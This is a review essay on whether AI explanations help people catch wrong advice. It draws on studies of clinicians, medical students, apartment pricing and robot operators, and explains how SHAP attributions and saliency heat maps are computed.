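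The heat map for the woman with heart failure is a problem because it is plausible. It makes the hazy area of lung quicker to inspect, so c is low, but inspecting the haze is unlikely to correct the diagnosis. If the chance of a correction is only 2%, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, so even a very quick check is hardly worth making.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in 5 of these, and all 5 showed complementary performance. Only 3 of the other 24 did, and in those 3, showing people just the advice and the system's confidence worked equally well.

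This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already published, and some of their decisions are debatable. In three of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of written reasons. Fok and Weld class these reasons as verifiable in the two studies where people could interact with the system, but not in the third. A stronger test would have independent judges rate whether the explanations allow verification before seeing any results. The argument is more convincing as an account of why attributions for uncertain predictions so often fail than as a rule for predicting which other explanations will succeed.

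### Annotations on brain scans

Medicine also has advice that an expert can check by looking. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which clinicians looked for bleeding inside the skull. The trial's design and number of participants match those of a study described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

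Fifty radiologists and 75 other physicians and medical trainees each read the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions. They had no advice in one session, saw the AI's prediction in another, and saw the prediction with annotations on the scan in the third. According to Yesil, the advice was wrong for 20% of the scans.

Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than accepting wrong advice, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Gaube and colleagues found that annotated advice reduced this underreliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases where the patient did have a bleed. *Calibrating Reliance* also found that underreliance was more common and more consequential than overreliance, in simulations where over 300 medical professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

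The result fits the verification argument in one way, because an annotation shows a radiologist where to look and she can judge for herself whether the bright area is blood. This is much closer to tracing a route than to checking a prognosis. Like the route, an annotation is more useful for checking a positive answer than a negative one. If the AI predicts that there is no bleed, it has nothing to mark, and the radiologist still has to search the whole scan. That could explain why annotations helped most in patients who had a bleed.

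The evidence that annotations made checking easier is weaker. Yesil reports that clinicians with correct annotated advice read each scan 1.81 seconds faster than clinicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 3.78 seconds faster to 0.16 slower). He suggests that inspecting the annotations used up the time they might have saved. Reading time is only a rough measure of effort, but this result shows no sign of the large saving that the highlighted routes offered in hard mazes.

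Yesil's main accuracy result compares correct annotated advice with no advice. The advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is right 80% of the time alone to about 88%. Part of that gain may come from the prediction, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations either. It also covers only correct advice, which improves the accuracy of anyone who follows it, whether or not they check it.

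The finding that annotations reduced underreliance has the same weakness. Clinicians may have looked at the marked area and recognised the blood, or the annotation may have just made the advice more persuasive. Showing clinicians the area that the AI mistook for blood should make them reject a false report of a bleed more often if annotations help them check, but accept it more often if annotations mainly persuade them. Gaube and colleagues do not report a fall in overreliance to match the fall in underreliance.

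## How explanations raise trust in wrong advice

An explanation can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. A physician may assume that a system is competent simply because it provides an explanation. She may read the reasons for one diagnosis and never look for reasons against it. She may also overestimate how well she understands the system and stop questioning it.

### Explanations without content

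A reason can persuade people even when it tells them nothing. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 93% if she added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if she gave a real reason. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, and only 24% agreed with or without it.

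Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with no explanation, a real explanation, or an empty one that conveyed no information. People reported similar trust with empty and real explanations. With only about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured reported trust, not whether people followed bad advice. The photocopier result suggests that empty reasons may persuade less when more is at stake, as in a diagnosis.

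People can trust numbers they can't interpret. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people simulated robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that gave only numbers. People with and without training in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with training associated them with logical calculation, while those without took them as a sign of intelligence. So a table of feature scores might reassure a physician who doesn't know what the scores mean, even if she knows something about AI.

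In an early study, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) asked clinicians who were not specialists in balance disorders to diagnose fictional patients with symptoms such as vertigo and falls. The clinicians typed in each patient's details and received a suggested diagnosis with an explanation that listed the facts behind it but gave them little information. The researchers had prepared all the diagnoses in advance and made half of them wrong.

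Four clinicians saw a full list of the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, while three saw only the examination results. Those with the full list accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses, and those with the shorter list accepted 7 of 12. Those with the full list rejected 1 of 13 correct diagnoses, and the others rejected 3 of 12. Trust ratings rose during the session for three of the four clinicians with the full list and one of the three with the shorter list.

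These numbers are far too small to establish a difference. One clinician in each group accepted all eight diagnoses, no group worked without an explanation, and Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The clinicians' comments as they worked are more informative. The full list only repeated facts they had just typed in, yet one clinician called it "proof that the system is matching the information with digital medical knowledge". Another accepted a diagnosis, saying "I guess this thing knows more than me."

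### Reasons for one answer

Most explanations support the answer the system has already given. In the X-ray example, a physician who reads only the heat map sees the case for pneumonia and no case for heart failure.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers used AI systems that were about as accurate as the people, so that each could contribute to the decision. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or written reasons for an answer. Some explanations covered only the AI's preferred answer, others covered its top two, and an adaptive version included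 the second answer only when the AI was unsure.

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the example with two displays, a physician given such explanations would act less as she does with display A and more as she does with display B, where she accepts nearly everything.

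Suppose a physician must choose among five drugs and gives drug B a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. An aid that picks the right drug in 73.4% of cases recommends B. If its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, it picks any particular wrong drug in 26.6 ÷ 4 = 6.65% of cases. The aid is then about 11 times as likely to recommend B when B is right as when another drug is right. The physician should therefore multiply her odds by 11, which raises her estimate from 30% to about 83%.

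Now suppose the aid adds a convincing paragraph in favour of B. If its paragraphs are equally convincing when it is wrong, this one is no evidence for B and she should stay at 83%. If she treats the paragraph as a sign that the aid is right and doubles her odds again, she reaches 90%. The extra confidence helps her if B is right but harms her if it is wrong. The paragraph is useful only if the aid's paragraphs are convincing more often when its advice is right, or if this one contains a fact she can check.

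### A test with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, built a similar model and tested it on 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, who were in their fourth to sixth years of training. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and offered five drugs, one of which was correct. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. In a preliminary test, the students got 61.7% of similar questions right without help.

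For each question, a student first spread 100 points over the five drugs according to how likely she thought each was to be correct. She then predicted how much the advice would sharpen her view, saw the advice, and spread the points again. The researchers paid students under a rule that rewarded them for stating their real probabilities. They randomly chose whether a student saw explanations, and whether the advice named a single drug or gave probabilities for two.

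One question concerned a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. According to its explanation, fenofibrate is particularly effective when triglycerides are so high, but a patient at such high risk should have a statin such as atorvastatin first. A student reading this would see the case for fenofibrate together with a reason to reject it.

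When the advice was right, students put an average of 87.4 points on the correct drug without an explanation and 93.7 with one. When the advice was wrong, they put an average of 14.3 points on the correct drug without an explanation and 9.4 with one. Because the advice was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by about 3.3 points. That average alone doesn't show that students did worse with explanations when the advice was wrong.

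The results also depended on whether the student's first choice was right:

| First choice | Advice | Points on the correct drug, no explanation | Points on the correct drug, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to RAIR and RSR, although they give average points rather than shares of decisions. They add up to 110.3 without explanations and 109.7 with them. By this rough measure, students who saw explanations followed the advice more but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

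Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate each student seemed to think the system was from how far she moved her points. For example, a student who started with 20 points on every drug and finished with 88 on the recommended one acted as if the system were right 88% of the time. When the advice was right, students with explanations acted on average as if the system were 88.2% accurate, which is 15.2 percentage points above its true accuracy, rounded by the researchers to 73%.

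Most of that gap was present without explanations. Students who saw none acted as if the accuracy were 83.9%, already 10.9 points too high, and explanations added only 4.3 points. Some of the 10.9 points may not be overtrust, because a student who recognises the right drug once she sees it named has good reason to move further towards the advice than the system's average accuracy would justify. The figures for wrong advice, where explanations raised the implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%, are better evidence of overtrust.

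When the advice was wrong, explanations also made students more certain of their answers. An index of certainty, which is 1 when a student puts all her points on one drug, rose from 0.840 to 0.886. For a student who divides her points between two drugs, this is roughly like going from 91 to 94 points on the preferred one.

Showing probabilities did not prevent the harm. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the correct drug by 6.6 among those who saw probabilities and by 3.1 among those who saw a single drug, though the smaller drop could be chance. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing story turns the system's stated uncertainty into false certainty. But the two drops have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance too. Even with an explanation, students who saw probabilities put more points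 on the correct drug (11.6) than students who saw a single drug with an explanation (7.3) or without one (10.4). When the advice was right, students who saw a single drug with an explanation put more points on the correct drug (95.6) than those who saw probabilities with an explanation (91.7). Most of the advice was right, so the single drug with an explanation did slightly better overall, at 72.1 points against 70.4.

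The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but they posted the results in December 2025 as a working paper, before peer review. In one worked example, a student moves from 30% to 85%, and the paper puts the implied accuracy at about 85%, but its formula gives about 77%. An earlier draft on Chapman University's website, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the benefit and harm as 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract but 6.3 and 4.9 in its table, which match the later version. These errors do not change the main comparison, which is based on the points students gave to the correct drug.

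Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they would have had little warning of when to ask for help.

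Students may be easier to mislead than practising doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay users less accurate when the AI was wrong, while experienced primary care physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

### The illusion of understanding

People often overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of things such as zips and flush toilets, then write out how they work. After writing their explanations, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

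Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use explanations of AI. They ran one study with 40 participants and another with 107 crowd workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants saw feature attributions for individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it by having them use what they knew.

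Explanations of single cases can lead experts to generalize wrongly about how a decision aid works. Suppose a physician sees ten patients for whom the aid gives a high score to the white-cell count. She may conclude that a high count always raises the aid's estimate of pneumonia. But the aid might use the count only when the patient also has a fever, and if all ten patients had fevers, their explanations would not show this. She would then wrongly expect a high count to raise the estimate for a patient without a fever.

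The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study formed even more detailed beliefs on less evidence. The researchers had told them only that the system had a database. One clinician concluded from the lists of facts that an algorithm "knows the latest research in medical knowledge", and another that the system made decisions the same way clinicians do, though no such algorithm existed.

None of this directly shows that an illusion of understanding makes people accept wrong advice. Chromik and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood the model, and a person can be wrong about how a system works while still doubting a particular answer. The link is plausible because someone who feels she understands a system has less reason to examine its next answer, but testing it requires an experiment that measures both the illusion and the acceptance of wrong advice.

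### When transparency lowers trust or changes nothing

Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave people a machine-learning tool to help them classify texts, varied how much of its workings they saw, and found that transparency could lower trust instead of raising it. Lower trust would help if people doubted only the wrong answers more, but it would cause underreliance if they also rejected right ones.

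In the study where crowd workers searched social media posts for signs of an epidemic, showing the system's confidence or its most influential keyword did not measurably change trust or the use of suggestions. Task difficulty mattered more. Ha and colleagues gave some participants an easy search, in which about 36% of posts related to illness, and others a hard one, in which about 9% did. People with the hard search were more inclined to accept suggestions, even though these were less accurate. The researchers call this overreliance, and it fits the idea that people rely on a system more when working alone takes more effort.

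Step-by-step reasoning has also helped physicians. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) report that physicians did 7.2% better when a language model showed its reasoning step by step than when it gave its standard output without an explanation, and 9.7% better than when it listed alternative diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. The overall gain alone would not prove that, because the students in Wuhan also became more accurate overall while doing worse with wrong advice. Still, physicians can compare each step of an argument with what they know, which may give them more chances to notice a mistake than a bare diagnosis does.

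Part of the disagreement may come from how good the reasons look to the user. The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study lost confidence when they saw the shorter list because they assumed the system had ignored the patient's history. One clinician, who usually focused more on the history and the patient's story, had less confidence in the system because the list mentioned only examinations. If people generally judge a system by whether its reasons resemble their own, sensible reasons will raise their trust and odd ones will lower it, whether or not the advice is right.

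The social media task itself is another possible cause. Participants could read the full text of any post by moving the pointer over it, so they hardly needed a keyword to judge whether a suggestion was relevant. A single word such as "flu" is also much less persuasive than a paragraph of medical reasoning. People tended to trust the suggestions even without an explanation, which left less room for one to raise trust. With roughly 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

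Experiments with the same type of task can produce different results. When people classified texts, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's answers, while Schmidt and colleagues found that transparency lowered trust. The experiments differed in what participants saw and in how the researchers measured their response, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

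## When more information hides an error

An explanation can do harm even if it persuades nobody, because reading about how the software works leaves a physician with less attention for the patient. In the X-ray example, a long table of feature scores next to the film could keep her from noticing the enlarged heart. This is information overload, in which a person has more information than she can take in and misses something important.

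*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that predicted them. The participants were lay people, so the experiments do not show how domain experts, such as estate agents or valuers, would respond.

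### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. The model was either open, showing the weight of each fact it used, or a black box, showing which facts it used but not how. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

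The formula of the two-fact model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula predicts $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000, so the prediction was about 10% too high. The formula is badly wrong for a small apartment with many bathrooms, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how little space is left for anything else.

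The researchers used two such apartments to test whether people would catch a large mistake. One had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model priced it at $1,190,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000, $700,000 more than it would predict for the same apartment with one bathroom. The invented apartment had no sale price for comparison, but the researchers were confident the prediction was far too high.

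Participants could see the number of bedrooms even when the model did not use it. Psychologists call this kind of situation the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts very well whether someone will go to the cinema each week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A physician often has similar information that a decision aid lacks, but it helps only if she notices it.

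### What people did with the open formula

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw the real price of each. They then judged twelve more, with the two odd ones last. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A comparison group worked without a model. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

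| | Open, two facts | Open, eight facts | Black box, two facts | Black box, eight facts | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Error in estimating the sale price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they estimated prices no more accurately than people with a black box. Having any model reduced the average error by roughly $100,000, and participants would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

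Showing people the model's weights did harm with the three-bathroom apartment, because they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box. The reported test statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, which is small. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The difference in the repeat was about 0.34 standard deviations.

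For the two-bathroom apartment, the estimates of people with an open model were further from the true price than those of people with a black box, by about 0.36 and 0.22 standard deviations in the two experiments. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction. Both results can hold because distance doesn't show whether an estimate is above or below the prediction. An estimate $200,000 above an inflated prediction is as far from it as one $200,000 below, but further from the true price.

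People without a model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with one. Seeing the model's wrong advice therefore caused some of the error, and showing its formula added to it.

### Estimating first, and flagging the odd apartment

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time the open model did no measurable harm. For the three-bathroom apartment, the difference between the open and black-box models was about 0.01 standard deviations.

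Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who had to price an apartment themselves may have looked at it more carefully. They also saw their own first estimate on the screen while revising it, whereas people in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction. People who understood the open formula guessed that its price would be high, and this guess may have pulled up their final estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

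The experiment cannot separate the two reasons, and its practice round was also shorter and did not include the model. A small preliminary test suggests that the timing of the first estimate matters. When people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it, those with the short open formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments. A physician who uses a simple risk score every day could absorb its mistakes in the same way, and her first opinion would then no longer be an independent check.

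The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. It had 800 participants, used only the two-fact model, and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. The researchers used a red message to tell half of the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and to ask them to take this into account. They also added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

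| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, rounded | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Open model, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Open model, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the open model took about $70,000 off the model's price for each apartment, while people with the black box took off about $180,000. The $110,000 gap is 0.35 to 0.37 standard deviations. Nobody in this experiment had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess cannot explain the gap.

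With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and fell from $110,000 to $50,000 for the smaller one. The remaining $50,000 gap could be due to chance, but a rough calculation suggests that the fall could be too. The message also lowered the estimates of people with the black box, so they had not fully allowed for the odd layout either. Even the best group probably paid too much attention to the model. That group valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million, when the formula would give only $816,000 with one bathroom.

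The message drew attention to the bathrooms and also told people to act on what they saw. The researchers also knew in advance which apartments were odd. They suggest training a separate model to detect unusual cases, which could work when the input is visibly strange, such as an X-ray taken at an angle the developers never used. It would be less likely to help the woman with heart failure, because elderly patients with a hazy lung and a high white-cell count are not rare.

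### Where the attention goes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that attending to the model takes people's attention away from the case. They mean visual attention to the items on a screen, not the effort of holding many things in memory.

Suppose a user has time to look at eight items on a screen. If the screen shows only eight facts about an apartment, she sees them all. If it also shows eight numbers about the model, and she picks eight of the 16 items at random, she has a 50% chance of seeing the number of bedrooms. But to spot the odd layout, she must compare bedrooms with bathrooms, and the chance that she sees both is 8/16 × 7/15, or about 23%. Real users do not choose items at random. An open formula that shows a price for each bathroom could draw their attention to the bathrooms and away from the bedrooms, making the comparison even less likely.

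The researchers looked for some of the evidence for overload only after seeing the results. In the first two experiments, people with the open eight-fact model, who had the most to read, were worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed it least on ordinary apartments, and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The differences in accuracy were small, at most about $16,000 in the first experiment, or 1% of the average price, and about 3% in the second.

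The number of facts had no strong effect on whether people caught the large mistakes. This does not fit well with the overload explanation, because if crowded screens make errors harder to notice, people should miss more of them with eight weights on the screen than with two. The researchers also did not track people's eyes or ask them to think aloud, so they could not observe what people paid attention to.

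Surprise could also explain the results. People with a black box guessed that the model's price would be lower than it was, which suggests they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. The high price would then have surprised them and given them a reason to doubt it. People with the open formula could work out the high price from the number of bathrooms, so they had less reason to be surprised. This would also explain why showing two weights did as much harm as showing eight, and the red message could have restored the missing doubt. Telling the two explanations apart would require eye tracking, or an open formula that takes almost no time to read.

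General trust in open models is a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, people with the open two-fact model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-fact black box (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference did not appear in the second experiment. If an open formula made people trust the model more in general, they should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, but in the first experiment they followed it slightly less closely.

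In *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, Schaffer (2017) reports a series of experiments on information tools. Explanations of complex algorithms, combined with controls for adjusting them, made people trust the tools more and follow their advice more, but also led them to form incorrect beliefs about the data. This fits the idea that learning about a tool can interfere with learning about the case, although the controls may have caused part of the effect.

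### Operators of automated equipment

The strongest evidence against the overload argument comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. An operator supervising several robots needs to know what the automation is doing to step in when it goes wrong. Schaffer cites the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of too little information. Ice disabled the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged. In his account, the pilots did not understand the system well enough to compensate and pulled the nose up.

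Many designers of operator displays use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model divides the information an operator needs from the software into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the software's goals and current plan, such as sending a particular boat to search a harbour.
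- Level 2 covers its reasoning, such as that this boat is the closest one with a working camera.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, such as the boat arriving in 12 minutes, and can include how uncertain this is.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested displays with three levels of transparency. Participants played an operator who sends unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, the software recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions at every level of transparency, and in three of the eight the software was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

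Participants performed better, trusted the software more and found it easier to use as transparency increased. Their response times and workload did not increase. The researchers measured workload both by asking participants and with objective data. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses.

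The result shows that more information doesn't necessarily make people perform worse. But operators could have done better overall just by accepting more of the correct recommendations, so the result isn't evidence that they caught more of the wrong ones.

Tests of related displays had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016) describes one display for soldiers working with a ground robot and another for managing a team of robotic vehicles. Greater transparency improved the joint performance of people and software. Participants' trust also matched the software's reliability more closely, which is better evidence of discernment than a rise in trust alone.

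The drawbacks of adding an item to a display can depend on what the item is. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report that adding the software's uncertainty to a display did not increase operators' trust any further, and that people could benefit from transparency without reporting more workload. In a test of another vehicle display, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable, yet operators performed better and relied more on the display's key parts.

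### Why apartments and robots gave different results

The content of the displays is a more promising explanation for the difference than expertise, since the people in Mercado and colleagues' experiment were playing the role of operators. The open apartment formula was the same for every apartment, so by the tenth it added no information but still took up space. The three levels of the operator model, by contrast, concern the plan in front of the user. An operator who knows that the software chose a boat because it was closest can compare that reason with the commander's orders.

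The missions also gave operators the information they needed to reject a wrong plan. Operators had intelligence reports and the commander's intentions, and they had reason to compare every plan with them. The apartment participants had no sign that the number of bedrooms would matter until the fourth experiment introduced the red message. That message made the apartment task more like a mission, and much of the harm from the open formula went away.

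Operators received wrong recommendations in three of every eight missions, so they had good reason to stay alert. The apartment participants saw the two extreme mistakes only at the end of a series in which the model had usually been helpful. Correcting a mistake was also harder for the apartment participants, because they had to come up with a new price if they doubted the model's. Operators who doubted the best plan could consider the second-best one on the same screen.

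Practice may have made a difference too. Mercado and colleagues' participants completed 24 missions, while most of the apartment experiments gave people ten or twelve test cases after a practice round. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were short and that longer studies could reveal more. With months of use, people might learn to read a formula quickly or to ignore it.

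Time pressure, the most intuitive explanation, fits the evidence poorly. Schaffer expects reading explanations to do little harm when people analyse data at leisure, but suggests that reading them could distract people who must act as new data arrives. Mercado and colleagues found no drawback in missions with several vehicles, which seem closer to the second situation. The apartment participants had up to 60 minutes for the session and still missed the mistakes. Time could matter more for clinicians, who may have only moments for each decision.

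No experiment has varied all these features within one task, so their relative importance is unknown. The physician with the X-ray resembles the operators in that her heat map is about a specific patient, as their displays are about a specific mission. But she is closer to the people pricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in that nothing on the screen directs her to the heart and the software offers no second diagnosis to consider.

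### Showing detail in stages

One possible remedy is to show less at first and let users ask for more. A physician might see only the diagnosis and one short reason, and open the full list of feature scores if she wanted it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user requests them, but they did not test this. Users would have more attention for the case, and anyone who needed the details, such as someone investigating a suspected fault, could still see them.

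*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) recommends short summaries by default for a different reason. The researchers gave 557 business students recommendations on matters such as hiring and budgets, with either a brief statement or six to eight points of reasoning. Students who saw the detailed reasoning felt slightly less ownership of the decision, with an average rating of 3.73 out of 5 against 3.84, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. This gives designers a reason to test shorter explanations, but the study did not measure whether students made better decisions or noticed errors.

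The main weakness of showing detail on request is that the user has to know when to ask. Suppose a decision aid makes 18 wrong diagnoses in 100 cases, and reading the details would expose 10 of them. If the physician opens the details in one case out of five, whether or not the diagnosis is wrong, she will catch only about 2 of the 10. The design works much better if she tends to open them when the diagnosis is wrong.

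In the maze experiments, people gave up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder, so physicians might likewise open the details when they find a case difficult. But the woman with heart failure may not seem like a difficult case. The diagnosis of pneumonia fits her hazy lung and high white-cell count, so a physician who accepts it has no obvious reason to open the list of inputs and ask what else could have raised the count. Software could open the details automatically for unusual cases, but it would need a way to recognise them, and hers might not be among them.

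## Whether the explanation describes what the system did

The open apartment formula was the model itself, so anyone who read it saw exactly how the software calculated a price. Decision aids built on neural networks usually show a post-hoc explanation instead, which comes from a separate calculation and may describe the network's own calculation badly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. An unfaithful heat map could mark the haze in the woman's lung when the network had responded to something else, and the physician couldn't tell from the picture. The reasons that language models write for their answers may also be unfaithful.

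### How SHAP divides an estimate among the inputs

SHAP is a popular feature attribution method for tables of data, such as ages and blood results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

SHAP starts from the model's average output over many patients. It then adds the facts about one patient, one input at a time, and records how far each addition moves the average. The order can matter, so SHAP averages the results over every possible order:

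φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, and M is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every S, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is always ½ when there are two inputs.

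Suppose a model gives an estimate of 80% for patients who have both a high white-cell count and a fever, and 20% for everyone else. Half of all patients have a high count and half have a fever, independently of each other, so a quarter have both. The average estimate is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35%. Among patients with a high count it is 50%, because half of them also have a fever, and among patients with a fever it is 50% too. For a patient with both:

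Score of the count = ½ × (50 − 35) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 22.5 points

The fever also scores 22.5, and 35 + 22.5 + 22.5 gives the estimate of 80%.

Suppose the physician knows that this patient's count is high only because of steroids. She might subtract its 22.5 points and conclude that the estimate should be 57.5%. But if she entered a normal count, the model would give 20%. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but a list of separate scores can't show that the two inputs raise this model's estimate only in combination.

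When inputs are correlated, SHAP can also give credit to one that the model never uses. Suppose another model uses only the count, giving 80% when it is high and 20% when it is not. Half of the patients have a high count, half have a fever, and 80% of those with a fever also have a high count. For a patient with both, SHAP's exact definition gives the count 21 points and the fever 9. The fever gets points because patients with a fever are more likely to have a high count.

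Lundberg and Lee describe a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. In this example it gives the count 30 points and the fever none, which describes the model better. However, the shortcut requires running the model on combinations of inputs that real patients rarely have, and those outputs may reveal little about how the model handles real patients. A further shortcut fills in unknown inputs with their averages, which is safe only if the model is linear, meaning each input adds a fixed amount per unit.

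Exact calculation is also slow. Twenty inputs have over a million possible combinations, so software usually samples some of them. LIME, which fits a simple model to cases near the patient's, avoids this calculation but uses rules of thumb to decide how much each nearby case counts. Lundberg and Lee show that, as a result, its scores may not add up to the model's output.

### How software makes a heat map

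For an X-ray, the inputs are pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several ways to turn them into a heat map. The simplest uses the gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to each pixel:

1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and obtains a score for pneumonia.
2. For every pixel, it calculates how much the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter.
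3. It colours the pixels with the largest effects.

Grad-CAM applies a similar calculation to one of the network's last layers. Each unit in that layer covers a region of the image, so Grad-CAM produces soft patches like the one over the woman's lung.

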